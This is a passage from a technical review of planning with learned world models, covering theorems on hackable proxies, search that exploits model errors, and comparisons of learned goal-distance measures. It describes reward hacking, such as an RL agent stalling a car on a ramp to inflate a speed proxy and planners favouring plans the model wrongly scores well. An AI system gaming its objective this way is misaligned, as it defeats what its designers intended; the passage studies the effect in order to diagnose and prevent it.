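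It is unclear how much this theorem matters for a planner. It assumes finitely many states and actions, which excludes a dot that can stand anywhere on a floor. Its definition is also very strict, because one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes another definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and call it hackable if the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. With recorded behaviour as the reference, this definition is much closer to what a designer of a planner needs to know.

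*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the strict definition to learned dynamics. The reward stays fixed, and the test is whether any two policies rank in opposite orders under the learned model and in the real environment. Such a pair exists in any set of policies that contains an open set, unless the two rankings agree completely or one of them treats all policies as equal. For finite sets, the paper shows that the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe model.

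It does bound how bad the reversals can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, measured as total variation distance. If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, the model never ranks one policy above another by more than 1 unit of total reward when the true environment ranks it below by more than 1 unit. An error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 101 steps needs an error of 0.01%. However, the bound is nearly useless for the planners in this literature. A model that predicts a single next latent and is even slightly wrong puts all its probability in the wrong place, so $\delta$ is 1 and the guarantee covers a horizon of only two steps.

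### How selection favours errors

The theorems establish that reversals exist, but a designer also wants to know how strongly a search favours them. In the simplest model of this, the predicted cost of each candidate is its true cost plus an independent random error with mean zero. If all candidates have the same true cost, the search just picks the one with the most favourable error. For $n$ normally distributed errors, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the expected size of the largest one, in standard deviations, as roughly

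$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4.$$

This comes to 2.88 for the 300 candidates of one CEM round and 3.83 for the 9,000 of a whole search. It grows slowly, reaching only 4.87 for a million candidates. But even if its cost estimates are correct on average, a planner with 9,000 candidates would underestimate the cost of its chosen plan by an average of almost four standard deviations.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in a paper on business decisions. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. For a choice among three options, a corrected table in Smith and Winkler (2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. So 3.83 is the upper limit for independent errors, reached when the candidates are equally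 good.

Independent errors of equal size make a planner overconfident, but they do not make its plans worse. Let the true costs of the candidates also follow a normal distribution, with variance $\tau^2$, and let the errors have variance $\sigma^2$. A candidate whose predicted cost is $x$ below the average then has an expected true cost

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,x$$

below the average. The fraction may be small, but it is positive, so a lower prediction still means a better plan on average. For more search to do harm, the errors have to be larger or more lopsided in some parts of the space of plans, and the search has to be able to move there.

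Real planners meet both conditions, because their candidates are not independent. Similar action sequences pass through the same network and get similar errors. Within one round this reduces the effect, since 300 near-copies of a plan have fewer distinct errors than 300 unrelated plans. Over several rounds it can greatly increase the effect. CEM resamples around its elites, so if the model underestimates costs in some region, that region supplies many elites and the next round samples it more densely. The search can move to where the error is largest, and that error may be far beyond four typical standard deviations.

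### Executing the plan after every round

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether this happens. They ran the standard CEM planner, took the plan it would have returned after each round, and executed it in the simulator from the original starting state. They recorded each plan's predicted cost and its true cost, which is the same latent distance computed from the image the agent actually reached. They used released models, with DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and LeWM on 200 problems each for Cube and TwoRoom.

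On Wall, success rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after the usual 30 rounds and to 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the true cost began to rise after round 11. The pattern was weaker on the other tasks, where success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

They then extended the test to thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, including a third released model (JEPA-WM) and a maze task (PointMaze). For each combination, they took the problems that at least one round's plan solved and counted how many the final plan failed.

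| Task and model | Solved problems lost with CEM | Solved problems lost with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Reacher, LeWM | 64 of 137 (47%) | – |
| Cube, LeWM | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |
| PushT, LeWM | 15 of 178 (8%) | – |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 (6%) | – |
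| PushT, DINO-WM | 0 of 46 (0%) | – |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0 of 50 (0%) | – |

Seven combinations, which together include all three models and both planners, lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%. These shares somewhat overstate the damage, because a problem counts as solved even if only one of the 30 plans happened to end at the goal. Comparing single rounds gives a more cautious figure. With CEM on Wall, the plans solved about 83 problems after round 11 and 58 after round 30, a net loss of 30% rather than 52%.

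To see why the plans got worse, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall at round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real, and the rest was model error. At round 20, only 44% was real. The simple model above suggests that as the candidates become more alike, the real differences between them shrink and errors account for more of the ranking. If the 44% average held for all candidates, the ranking would still favour better plans, so the errors were presumably worst among the candidates with the lowest predicted costs.

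The paper traces most of the damage on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both and predicts that an action changes the position by half as much as it really does, so the search settled on plans with actions that are too large. After further training on corrected positions, the share of lost problems with CEM fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. The same further training on uncorrected positions barely helped, so the improvement came mainly from the correction. The paper also describes a way to repair the planner without correcting the data.

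This fault differs from the one in TwoRoom, where You's group found that planners got trapped even when given the exact outcome of every candidate plan. On Wall, the latent distance would have assigned the bad plans a high cost if the model had predicted their outcomes correctly. A search ranks plans only by their final cost, so it can exploit an error in the prediction as easily as one in the distance.

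Common benchmarks can hide this. The released evaluation for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse, and then lets the agent replan. Under these rules, CEM solves 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% by its second.

### Earlier evidence from planners and learning agents

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In an adversarial attack, someone adjusts an input until a network gives the output they want. They warned that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to find a plan that exploits the model's errors. In one experiment, they trained a model of a simulated chemical reactor on about half a million steps of operation, then used 10,000 gradient updates to improve a 300-step plan for its three valves.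 The plan switched the valves abruptly, the simulated reactor departed far from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit.

They also compared predicted and true rewards on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints to control. Tian and colleagues summarise a case from that paper in which the true return fell over the planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high. The gap was much wider with a gradient-based planner than with CEM. When the agent replanned after every action, CEM performed well, but the gradient-based planner failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. CEM had an advantage because the models were trained on data collected with CEM. On Cartpole, a balancing task with a single action dimension, neither planner found model errors to exploit.

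Boney and colleagues caution that if each new search starts from the previous plan, it continues the same optimisation, so the planner searches longer per action than its settings specify. The plan may therefore keep drifting towards the model's errors even when the planner receives new images.

In reinforcement learning, the search consists of training a policy, and a larger network or longer training makes it stronger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly once the agents reached a certain size.

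In one of the sudden cases, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The aim is a short average journey for everyone, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and never merged, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway could drive faster. A designer who had tried only small networks would not have seen this failure.

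A proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still be unsafe to optimize. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the correlation was clearly positive, even for agents that exploited the proxy. The one exception was the merging car, where the correlation was negative. A correlation describes typical behaviour, but the outcome of a search depends on the options ranked highest, as with the empty translations.

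### When more search helps

More search usually helps, as several of the studies above show. Beam search translated better than greedy search. Success on Wall rose for 11 rounds before it fell. Four of the nine flawed proxies never led to a lower true reward, and in one of these cases, an aeroplane game, larger networks scored better on the true reward too.

Exact search can also help once the bad solutions are excluded. When Stahlberg and Byrne allowed only outputs of the same length as the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 and ordinary beam search 37.0 on the same sentences. But the restriction has to rule out the kind of bad solution the model favors. When they required only that the output be longer than a quarter of the original sentence, exact search returned many translations that were 30% to 50% of the original's length.

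Adding search to a planner has mixed results for the same reason. When Tian and colleagues tripled the number of candidates per round, the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.45 on Wall but fell from 0.64 to 0.59 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.76 on TwoRoom. They found no significant gain on any of the three tasks.

When a planner fails, then, the designer needs to know whether the search missed a good plan or found a bad one with a lower cost. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, calls it a search error if the procedure misses the best-scoring translation, and a model error if a worse translation gets the better score. The designer of a planner can distinguish the two with a plan that is known to reach the goal, such as the recorded actions between start and goal. One extra rollout gives its predicted cost, which the designer compares with that of the failed plan:

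- If the known plan has the lower cost, the search missed it. More candidates, fresh starting points or a different search method may help.
- If the failed plan has the lower cost, a more thorough search will not lead back to the known plan. The fault lies in the predictions or in the distance.

Tian and colleagues could compare the failed final plan with an earlier successful one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In every case the failed plan had the lower predicted cost, so the search did not lose the successful plan by chance.

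*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) makes a similar comparison for one PushT search. CEM reached a latent cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's recorded actions, while its actions moved further from the expert's and grew to 2.3 times their maximum size. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a plan can differ from the expert's and still work. The designer would also have to execute the plan and see it fail.

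By contrast, when predictions are exact, this test classifies the opening failures in TwoRoom as search errors. An exhaustive search from the original start would have solved these problems, but sampling more candidates helped little.

The test is incomplete because a failed plan with a lower cost than the recorded actions may still have a higher cost than another plan that reaches the goal. A system can also have faults in both its search and its cost. In machine translation, beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences, and that translation was often empty. A designer who fixes a search error should therefore also execute the new plans, because the stronger search may reveal a worse fault in the cost.

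## Choosing a measure of distance to the goal

If the cost is the distance to the goal, only the goal has a cost of zero, so an agent can't get the lowest cost by standing still or going round in circles. Squared latent distance also has this property, unless the encoder maps another state to the same latent as the goal.

This is enough to rank the candidate plans only when one of them reaches the goal. When none does, as in the TwoRoom failures, the planner needs a cost that is lower when fewer steps to the goal remain.

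### The steps-to-go distance

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, define a distance that has this property exactly. The steps-to-go distance from a state $s$ to a goal $g$ is

$$d^*(s,g) = \min\{\,T : \text{some sequence of } T \text{ actions leads from } s \text{ to } g\,\},$$

and it is infinite if no sequence leads there. Take a deterministic world, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent that always moves to the next state with the lowest $d^*$ will reach any goal that it can reach at all. The proof is short. Suppose $n$ steps remain, with $n$ at least 1.

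1. Some sequence of $n$ actions reaches the goal. After its opening action, the other $n-1$ actions finish the journey, so the agent can move to a state with a distance of at most $n-1$.
2. No action leads to a state with a distance below $n-1$. Otherwise that action, followed by the shorter route, would reach the goal in fewer than $n$ steps.
3. The lowest distance on offer is therefore exactly $n-1$, and the agent moves to a state that has it. After $n$ such moves the distance is 0, and only the goal has a distance of 0.

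The agent cannot loop, because each move lowers the distance by one. It cannot get stuck in a corner either, because every state from which the goal is reachable has a neighbour with a lower distance.

A planner makes the same choices with any cost that ranks states in the same order as $d^*$, and one that looks many steps ahead can also tolerate errors. Suppose an estimate of $d^*$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ steps, and the planner compares all plans of $H$ steps. From a state $n \ge H$ steps from the goal, the best plan ends $n-H$ steps away, where the estimate is at most $n-H+\varepsilon$. The plan with the lowest estimate is also within this bound, so it ends at most $n-H+2\varepsilon$ steps from the goal. The planner therefore gets closer whenever $\varepsilon < H/2$. A planner that executes 25 actions per search can tolerate errors of 12 steps while the goal is far away.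 Near the goal, the same errors could leave it up to 24 steps short, so the estimate must be much more accurate there.

### Moves that cannot be undone

Steps-to-go obeys the triangle inequality, since a detour through a third state cannot be shorter than the shortest route, but it can differ by direction. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. If one action leads from $s$ to $g$ and nothing leads back, then $d^*(s,g)=1$ and $d^*(g,s)=\infty$. A symmetric distance gives both directions the same value, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Every cost of the form $\lVert E(s)-E(g)\rVert$ is symmetric and has this problem, however well the encoder $E$ is trained.

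A distance that ignores direction can mislead a planner. Suppose the goal is a cube at the edge of a table, and one recording shows the cube falling off that edge in a single step. Under a distance learned from that recording, a cube on the floor is one step from the goal. A plan that drops the cube then has a lower cost than one that ends with the cube in the gripper, five steps from the goal, even if the arm can't reach the floor. In TwoRoom the dot can go back the way it came, so treating distance as symmetric does little harm.

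### Why image distances stop rising

The most direct way to compare two images is to add up the differences between their pixels. If each image shows a dot on a plain floor, this sum stops growing once the dots' positions no longer overlap, so a dot one width from the goal has the same cost as a dot in another room. In scenes with a robot, as You and colleagues note, large objects such as the arm dominate the sum. A plan that puts the arm in the right pose could score well even with a cube in the wrong place.

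Distances between latents should be a better measure, and they are over short ranges. Singh encoded recorded TwoRoom positions and compared the latent distance with the true distance for 7,140 pairs, without any planning.

| True distance (units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.10 |
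| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.12 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.03 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | negative |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | negative |

The measure stops rising at about 80 units and falls beyond about 120. It drops only about 3% between 80 and 300 units, so it is nearly flat over most of the floor. The planner's results match this pattern. With goals 100 recorded steps from the start, it solved every episode that began less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. Of the 37 failures, 26 ended farther from the goal than they had begun, at a median of 1.41 times the starting distance.

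Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, explain why such a plateau can arise. For two latents $X$ and $Y$ recorded $k$ steps apart, the average squared distance is

$$D(k) = \lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_X + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_Y - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,C(k),$$

where the $\mu$ are their means, the $\Sigma$ terms their total variances, and $C(k)$ the covariance between them. When Yu and Ye measured these terms in two maze tasks, the means and variances hardly changed with $k$. The distance grows because the covariance shrinks, and it levels off when the covariance does.

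The height of Singh's plateau fits this account. LeWM's training pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions. Two independent draws from that distribution have an expected squared distance of $2 \times 192 = 384$, which corresponds to a distance of about 19.6. So beyond 40 units, two positions in the same building are about as far apart in latent space as two unrelated images. This would not explain the slight fall at the end, and Singh does not give a cause for the plateau or the fall.

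An average over many pairs also hides local dips. For one TwoRoom goal, You and colleagues compared the cost of every position with the length of the shortest open path to the goal. The rank correlation (where 1 means the same order) was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole floor because of false low-cost basins like those that trapped the dot. In the other three tasks, the median cost similarly rose over a short range and then flattened.

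A model that predicts better does not necessarily have better distances. Sommer and Schilling prove this by multiplying every latent by an invertible matrix $A$ and adjusting the dynamics model to match:

$$E_A(s) = A\,E(s), \qquad P_A(z,a) = A\,P(A^{-1}z,\,a).$$

If a model predicts perfectly, stretching the axes of its latent space and adjusting its predictor to match keeps the predictions perfect but changes the distances. Suppose two states differ from the goal by $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Stretching the horizontal axis tenfold puts the first state ten times as far from the goal as the second, and stretching the vertical axis instead does the opposite. LeWM's Gaussian penalty discourages such stretching, but it does not make distance match the number of steps to the goal.

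Singh compared four trained models and found that their ranking by success on distant goals matched their ranking by the quality of the distance. The two models whose latent distance kept rising solved 80% and 66% of the episodes, and the two whose distance reached a plateau solved 26% and 14%. With four models, the rankings would match by chance one time in 24, and the models also differed in how many past frames they used and how they encoded actions. Singh adds that success fell as one-step prediction improved, but the reported numbers don't support this, because the most accurate model solved 26% and the next most accurate solved 14%.

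### Decoding the position

The latents do contain the position. Singh fitted a linear regression from latents to coordinates on 350 images, and on 150 others it was off by 1.7 units on average. But position contributes very little to the squared latent distance. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the difference between a predicted latent and the goal latent into the two directions that encode the dot's coordinates and the remaining 190. The two position directions supplied less than 1% of the squared distance. On a set of difficult TwoRoom goals, a planner that used only those two directions solved 90.8% of the episodes, while planners that used only the other 190 or the full latent distance each solved 1.7%.

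An obvious replacement is to decode the position from each predicted latent and use the distance between decoded positions as the cost. Singh changed only the cost, keeping the same model and search. With goals 100 steps away and 150 actions allowed, success rose from 26% to 88%. On the weights released with LeWorldModel, it rose from 14% to 70%. With goals 25 steps away, the change made no real difference, with 47 of 50 episodes solved before and 46 after.

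The method needs a few hundred images with known positions, and a task whose progress depends on something a simple regression can estimate. It also measures straight-line distance, so two points on opposite sides of the wall count as close even though the dot has to go through the door to get from one to the other.

### Learning distance from the order of frames

Recorded episodes show how many steps separate two frames, even without position labels. If frames 12 and 40 come from the same episode, the recorded actions led from one to the other in 28 steps, so the shortest route takes at most 28. Singh trained a small network, called a head because it sits on top of the frozen encoder, to predict the recorded number of steps between two frames from their latents.

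Planning with the head's prediction as the cost solved 98% of goals at both 25 and 100 steps away. When the planner was allowed 50 actions, using this cost raised success on the 100-step goals from 20% to 92%. The planner typically took 24 to 49 steps to reach goals that had taken the recorded agent 100, so the recorded separations considerably overstate the true distance, but they still put the states in a useful order.

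This head is less accurate than the decoded position by the usual measure, correlation with straight-line distance (0.82 against 0.99). Yet planning with the head reached 49 of 50 distant goals, compared with 44 for the decoded position. To find out why, Singh compared pairs of positions that were equally far apart in a straight line, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. For pairs 60 to 80 units apart, the head predicted 45 steps within a room and 56 across the wall. Over all the distances tested, its cost was 24% higher across the wall than within a room. Squared latent distance was 4% lower across the wall, and the decoded position does not distinguish the two cases. The recorded agents had to use the door, so their frame counts include the detour.

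A difference of five episodes out of 50, with one trained model, is weak evidence that this detour explains the better planning. Li and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with three models. On their difficult goals, planning succeeded in 94.2% of episodes with decoded position and 97.5% with a head trained on frame separation, a difference of four episodes out of 120.

Their head, called a trajectory reachability metric (TRM), takes as input the two latents, their difference and the absolute value of that difference, and learns from 100,000 pairs. They tested it on 100 held-out episodes with especially distant goals, half of them across the wall. The success rate rose from 7.0% to 96.7% with LeWM and from 32.7% to 84.0% with PLDM. A head of the same size trained on shuffled labels solved none of the episodes, so the gain came from the time labels.

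Li and colleagues chose training pairs with separations drawn evenly from the whole length of an episode. When they used only pairs at most 50 steps apart, success on the difficult goals fell from 97.5% to 36.7%. Long separations are noisy labels, and among pairs 76 to 100 steps apart their correlation with the true path length was only 0.20, compared with 0.86 over all pairs. But a distant goal requires only a rough estimate, as the calculation above shows, and a head trained without distant pairs may not provide even a rough one.

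The pairs must also cover the places that connect one region to another. In a test on one model, Li and colleagues trained heads on true path lengths instead of frame counts and varied where the training states came from. The planner solved 0% of episodes when no training states were near the door and 100% when half of them were. A head trained on one floor plan did not transfer to another with the wall turned by 90 degrees. On PushT, even heads trained on the true state of the task raised success only from 40.0% to 52.7% at 50 steps and from 16.0% to 22.0% at 75.

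Yu and Ye drop the step counts and train only on order. They take three latents from one recording: an anchor $z_t$, a nearer state $k$ steps later and a farther state another $\Delta$ steps after that. Their distance is $d(a,b)=\alpha\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert$, where $f$ is a small network and $\alpha$ a learned scale, and the training loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\bigr).$$

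The loss is zero when the farther state's distance exceeds the nearer state's by at least a margin $m$. This method, Time-to-Goal, raised the average success rate across four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%.

| Task | Latent distance | Time-to-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 18.0% | 58.7% |
| Four rooms with distracting objects | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% |
| PushT | 40.0% | 51.3% |

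On Cube, Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon, so the new distance may not account for all of the improvement there. At the longest separations in the two navigation tasks, latent distance picked the state closer in time to the goal in 53% and 50% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Time-to-Goal picked it in 68% and 62%. The improvement is modest, but a planner compares hundreds of candidates, so even a weak preference for the closer state can help.

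The training triples compare two states by how long it took to reach them from a common start, whereas the planner compares two states by how long it will take to reach a common goal from them. These comparisons are equivalent when the distance is symmetric, so the method relies on movements taking about as long backwards as forwards, which is not the case when a cube is dropped.

### Real states and imagined states

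All these heads learn from encoded images, but the planner applies them to latents predicted by the dynamics model. This difference hardly matters if the predictions are good. On Singh's own model, the head's average error was 12.5 frames for encoded images and 12.9 for predicted latents. On the released LeWorldModel weights, which have a larger one-step prediction error, it rose from 10.4 to 18.0 frames.

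Singh then trained a head for the released weights on both kinds of state, using predictions made from the recorded actions. With this head, the error increased by only 11%, from 7.4 to 8.2 frames. Planning with it still solved only 34% of the distant goals, compared with 70% when planning with the decoded position.

Singh attributes the nonlinear head's worse performance to predicted latents drifting away from real ones. A nonlinear network can give arbitrary values for inputs unlike its training data, while a linear readout degrades gradually. But the head had already trained on imagined states and was fairly accurate on them, so the mismatch that Singh measured cannot be the whole explanation. The accuracy test may have been too easy, because it used states predicted from recorded actions. CEM tries many action sequences that no recorded agent would have used, and its search can concentrate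 on those for which the head underestimates the distance to the goal. Nobody has tested this explanation on the released weights.

A designer who trains a head to predict distance to the goal should measure its error on the states the model predicts for the planner's own candidate plans. Running some of those plans in a simulator, or a few in real trials, can check this error. If it is large, the decoded position is a safer choice where it is available.

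### Estimating whether the goal is within reach

In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train on imagined states from the outset. Their method, RC-aux (for reachability correction), has a head that estimates the probability $R(z,z',h)$ that an agent can get from $z$ to $z'$ within $h$ steps, rather than the number of steps needed. With perfect knowledge, this probability would be 1 if $d^*\le h$ and 0 otherwise.

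The labels again come from recordings. If $z'$ occurred $\Delta$ steps after $z$, the label is 1 for budgets of at least $\Delta$ and 0 for smaller ones. Because the label depends on the budget, the head must learn how far apart two frames are in time, not just whether they come from the same episode. Frames from different episodes count as unreachable. Some labels are wrong, because the recorded route may not be the shortest and a state from another episode may be close by. The order of the two states matters, so the head can represent irreversible moves.

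During planning, the head looks at each intermediate state of a plan and estimates whether the goal is reachable in the steps that remain. The highest of these estimates, $R(\tau)$, reduces the latent distance:

$$C(\tau) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g\rVert^2 \cdot \max\bigl(\mu,\; 1-\lambda R(\tau)\bigr),$$

with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and a small floor $\mu$. At $\lambda=0.85$, the highest weight tried, a plan with a certain route to the goal keeps 15% of its latent distance. A plan that ends in a false basin gets no reduction, but no penalty either, so it can still win if its latent distance is low enough.

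On Wall, RC-aux raised success from 52.8% to 83.6%. It also retrains the encoder and the dynamics model, and much of the gain came from that retraining. Training the model on longer rollouts, without the reachability labels, raised success to 69.6%. Adding the labels raised it to 74.8% with plain latent distance as the cost, and using the head in the planner raised it to 83.6%. Replacing the labels with a directed step count lowered success under plain latent distance from 74.8% to 63.6%. On PushT, RC-aux made no difference.

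### Shortest paths between recorded latents

You et al. observe that latent distance is reliable over short ranges. They suggest that the latents lie near a curved surface, as cities lie on the globe, and that a straight line between distant latents cuts through the inside. Their neighbourhood graph cost (NGC) instead measures distance along the surface in short hops. It needs no further network training.

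1. Encode 5,000 images taken at random from the recordings. Their latents $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the nodes of a graph.
2. Connect two nodes if each is among the 15 nearest neighbours of the other, and give the connection a length equal to their latent distance. If the graph falls into separate parts, join them by the shortest available connections.
3. Compute the shortest path length $D_{ij}$ between every pair of nodes, once and in advance.
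4. For a predicted latent $q$ and a goal latent $g$, find the four nearest nodes of each, $\mathcal N_4(q)$ and $\mathcal N_4(g)$.

The cost is then

$$C(q,g) = \begin{cases} \lVert q-g\rVert & \text{if } \lVert q-g\rVert \le \min(\rho_q,\rho_g),\\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{i\in\mathcal N_4(q),\; j\in\mathcal N_4(g)} \bigl(\lVert q-v_i\rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j-g\rVert\bigr) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

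where $\rho_q$ and $\rho_g$ are the distances from $q$ and $g$ to their 15th-nearest nodes. Close to the goal the cost is the ordinary latent distance, which is accurate there. Farther away it is the length of the path through the graph. The table of path lengths takes up about 100 megabytes, and a search takes at most 7% longer than before.

| Task and goal offset | Latent distance | NGC |
|---|---|---|
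| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 27.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher, 100 steps | 80.6% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| PushT, 100 steps | 12.8% | 27.9% |

The gain could instead have come from the distance between $q$ and a recorded latent, which the cost includes and which penalises predictions unlike anything in the recordings. To separate the two effects, You and colleagues kept this penalty and replaced the path lengths $D_{ij}$ with straight-line distances between the same nodes. Success on the distant TwoRoom goals was then 41.3%, so most of the improvement came from the paths. On the released weights, where Singh's head did badly, NGC raised success at 75 steps from 28.0% to 95.1%. The tests of Singh's head and NGC used different goal offsets and evaluation rules, but the result suggests that some costs that account for the wall can work despite poor predictions.

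The graph fails when a connection passes through an obstacle. In TwoRoom, two points on either side of the wall can have similar latents, and the graph is more likely to join them when it has fewer nodes or more neighbours per node. With half the nodes, one connection crossed the wall and success fell from 95.7% to 73.3%. With 60 neighbours per node, success fell to 45.0%. Even with the default settings, two connections crossed the wall in one of nine combinations of trained model and node sample. The planner solved 16% of the 33 test pairs whose shortest path used those connections, and 96% of the other 67. A designer can find such connections in TwoRoom by drawing the graph on the floor plan, but they would be hard to spot in a task with many dimensions.

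Contact between objects is also a problem. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder places these two states close together, the graph does too. The graph's connections have no direction, and their lengths are in latent units, which need not be proportional to the number of steps.

### Directed distances

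Sommer and Schilling learn a distance that can differ by direction. Their network maps each latent to two vectors, $u$ and $v$, and the distance is

$$V(z,z_g) = \lVert u(z)-u(z_g)\rVert + \max_j \max\bigl(0,\; v_j(z_g)-v_j(z)\bigr).$$

The $u$ term is the same in both directions, while the $v$ term can be large in one direction and zero in the other. Their sum always obeys the triangle inequality.

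The training target is the exact number of steps to the goal only when the goal lies a few steps ahead in the recording. Otherwise it is the number of steps to a slightly later state plus the network's current estimate of the distance from there to the goal. This method, temporal-difference learning, can combine recordings. If one episode leads to a door and another leads away from it, the network can learn the distance between two places that no single episode connects. The loss also weights overestimates about 32 times as heavily as underestimates, which pulls the estimates towards the shortest recorded times rather than the average.

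On TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, this distance raised success from 13.3% to 73.0% with CEM and a LeWM model, but lowered it slightly with PLDM, from 52.0% to 49.3%. On Reacher, latent distance was clearly better, with 98.7% success against 88.0%, and 80.3% against 63.3% when the arm had to come closer to the target. These goals were all within the planner's 25-step horizon, where precision near the goal matters more than ranking distant states correctly. On Cube, where direction should matter most, success rose from 58.0% to 77.7% at 100 steps, but a robot that does nothing already succeeds in 45.3% of those episodes.

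Discounting can make learned distances unreliable over long ranges. Seo and Park (2026), in *ChronoForest*, use a value that counts $-1$ for every step, discounted by $\gamma$, and convert it into steps:

$$V = -\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \frac{\log\bigl(1+(1-\gamma)V\bigr)}{\log\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the true value cannot fall below $-100$. An error of 1 in $V$ changes the estimated distance by about one step when the goal is 20 steps away and by about 20 steps when it is 300 away. At 500 steps, the same error can push the estimate of $V$ below $-100$, where the logarithm is undefined. Seo and Park use these distances only to guide short stretches, and they check longer connections by searching for an actual route.

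These ideas are older than the current models. Sommer and Schilling credit the distance in time steps to Hartikainen and colleagues' 2020 work on dynamical distances, and its directed form to Wang and colleagues' 2023 work on quasimetric reinforcement learning. In 2021, the MBOLD method combined a learned distance with a model that predicts images.

### Comparing the measures

For a new task, latent distance is a reasonable first measure if the goals are near. Plotting it against the number of frames between observations in a few recordings shows roughly where it stops rising, without running the planner. Beyond that range, the choice of measure depends mainly on what data the designer has.

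| Measure | What it needs | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Goal image | Objects that nearly overlap their goal position | Flat once they no longer overlap; large objects dominate |
| Latent distance | Encoder | Short range; Reacher within the horizon | Plateau and false basins farther away |
| Decoded position | A few hundred images with known positions | Open space; models with weaker predictions | Ignores walls; some tasks have no simple position to decode |
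| Frame-separation head, including TRM | Recordings in order, with long gaps and all passages covered | Distant goals in TwoRoom | Unfamiliar imagined states; new layouts; irreversible moves |
| Time-to-Goal | Recordings in order | Mazes; smaller gains on PushT | Assumes that moves take as long backwards as forwards |
| RC-aux | Recordings in order and retraining of the model | Wall | No gain on PushT; labels miss shorter routes |
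| NGC | Recorded images in any order | TwoRoom and Reacher | Connections through walls; contact between objects |
| Directed distance | Recordings in order and temporal-difference training | Distant goals with LeWM; Cube | Less precise near the goal; unreliable at very long range |

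## Goals beyond the horizon and the moment at which distance is scored

Because a planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, it can fail even when its cost is a distance to the goal. If the goal lies beyond the horizon and the route begins by leading away from it, every plan that follows the route may have a higher cost than standing still, so the agent stalls. If the goal lies within the horizon, a plan that reaches it only at the last step can have as low a cost as one that reaches it at once, so an agent that replans before the last step may keep putting off its arrival. An exact steps-to-go distance would prevent the stall but not the delay, because plans that arrive early and plans that arrive late both end at a distance of zero.

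### A route that begins by leading away

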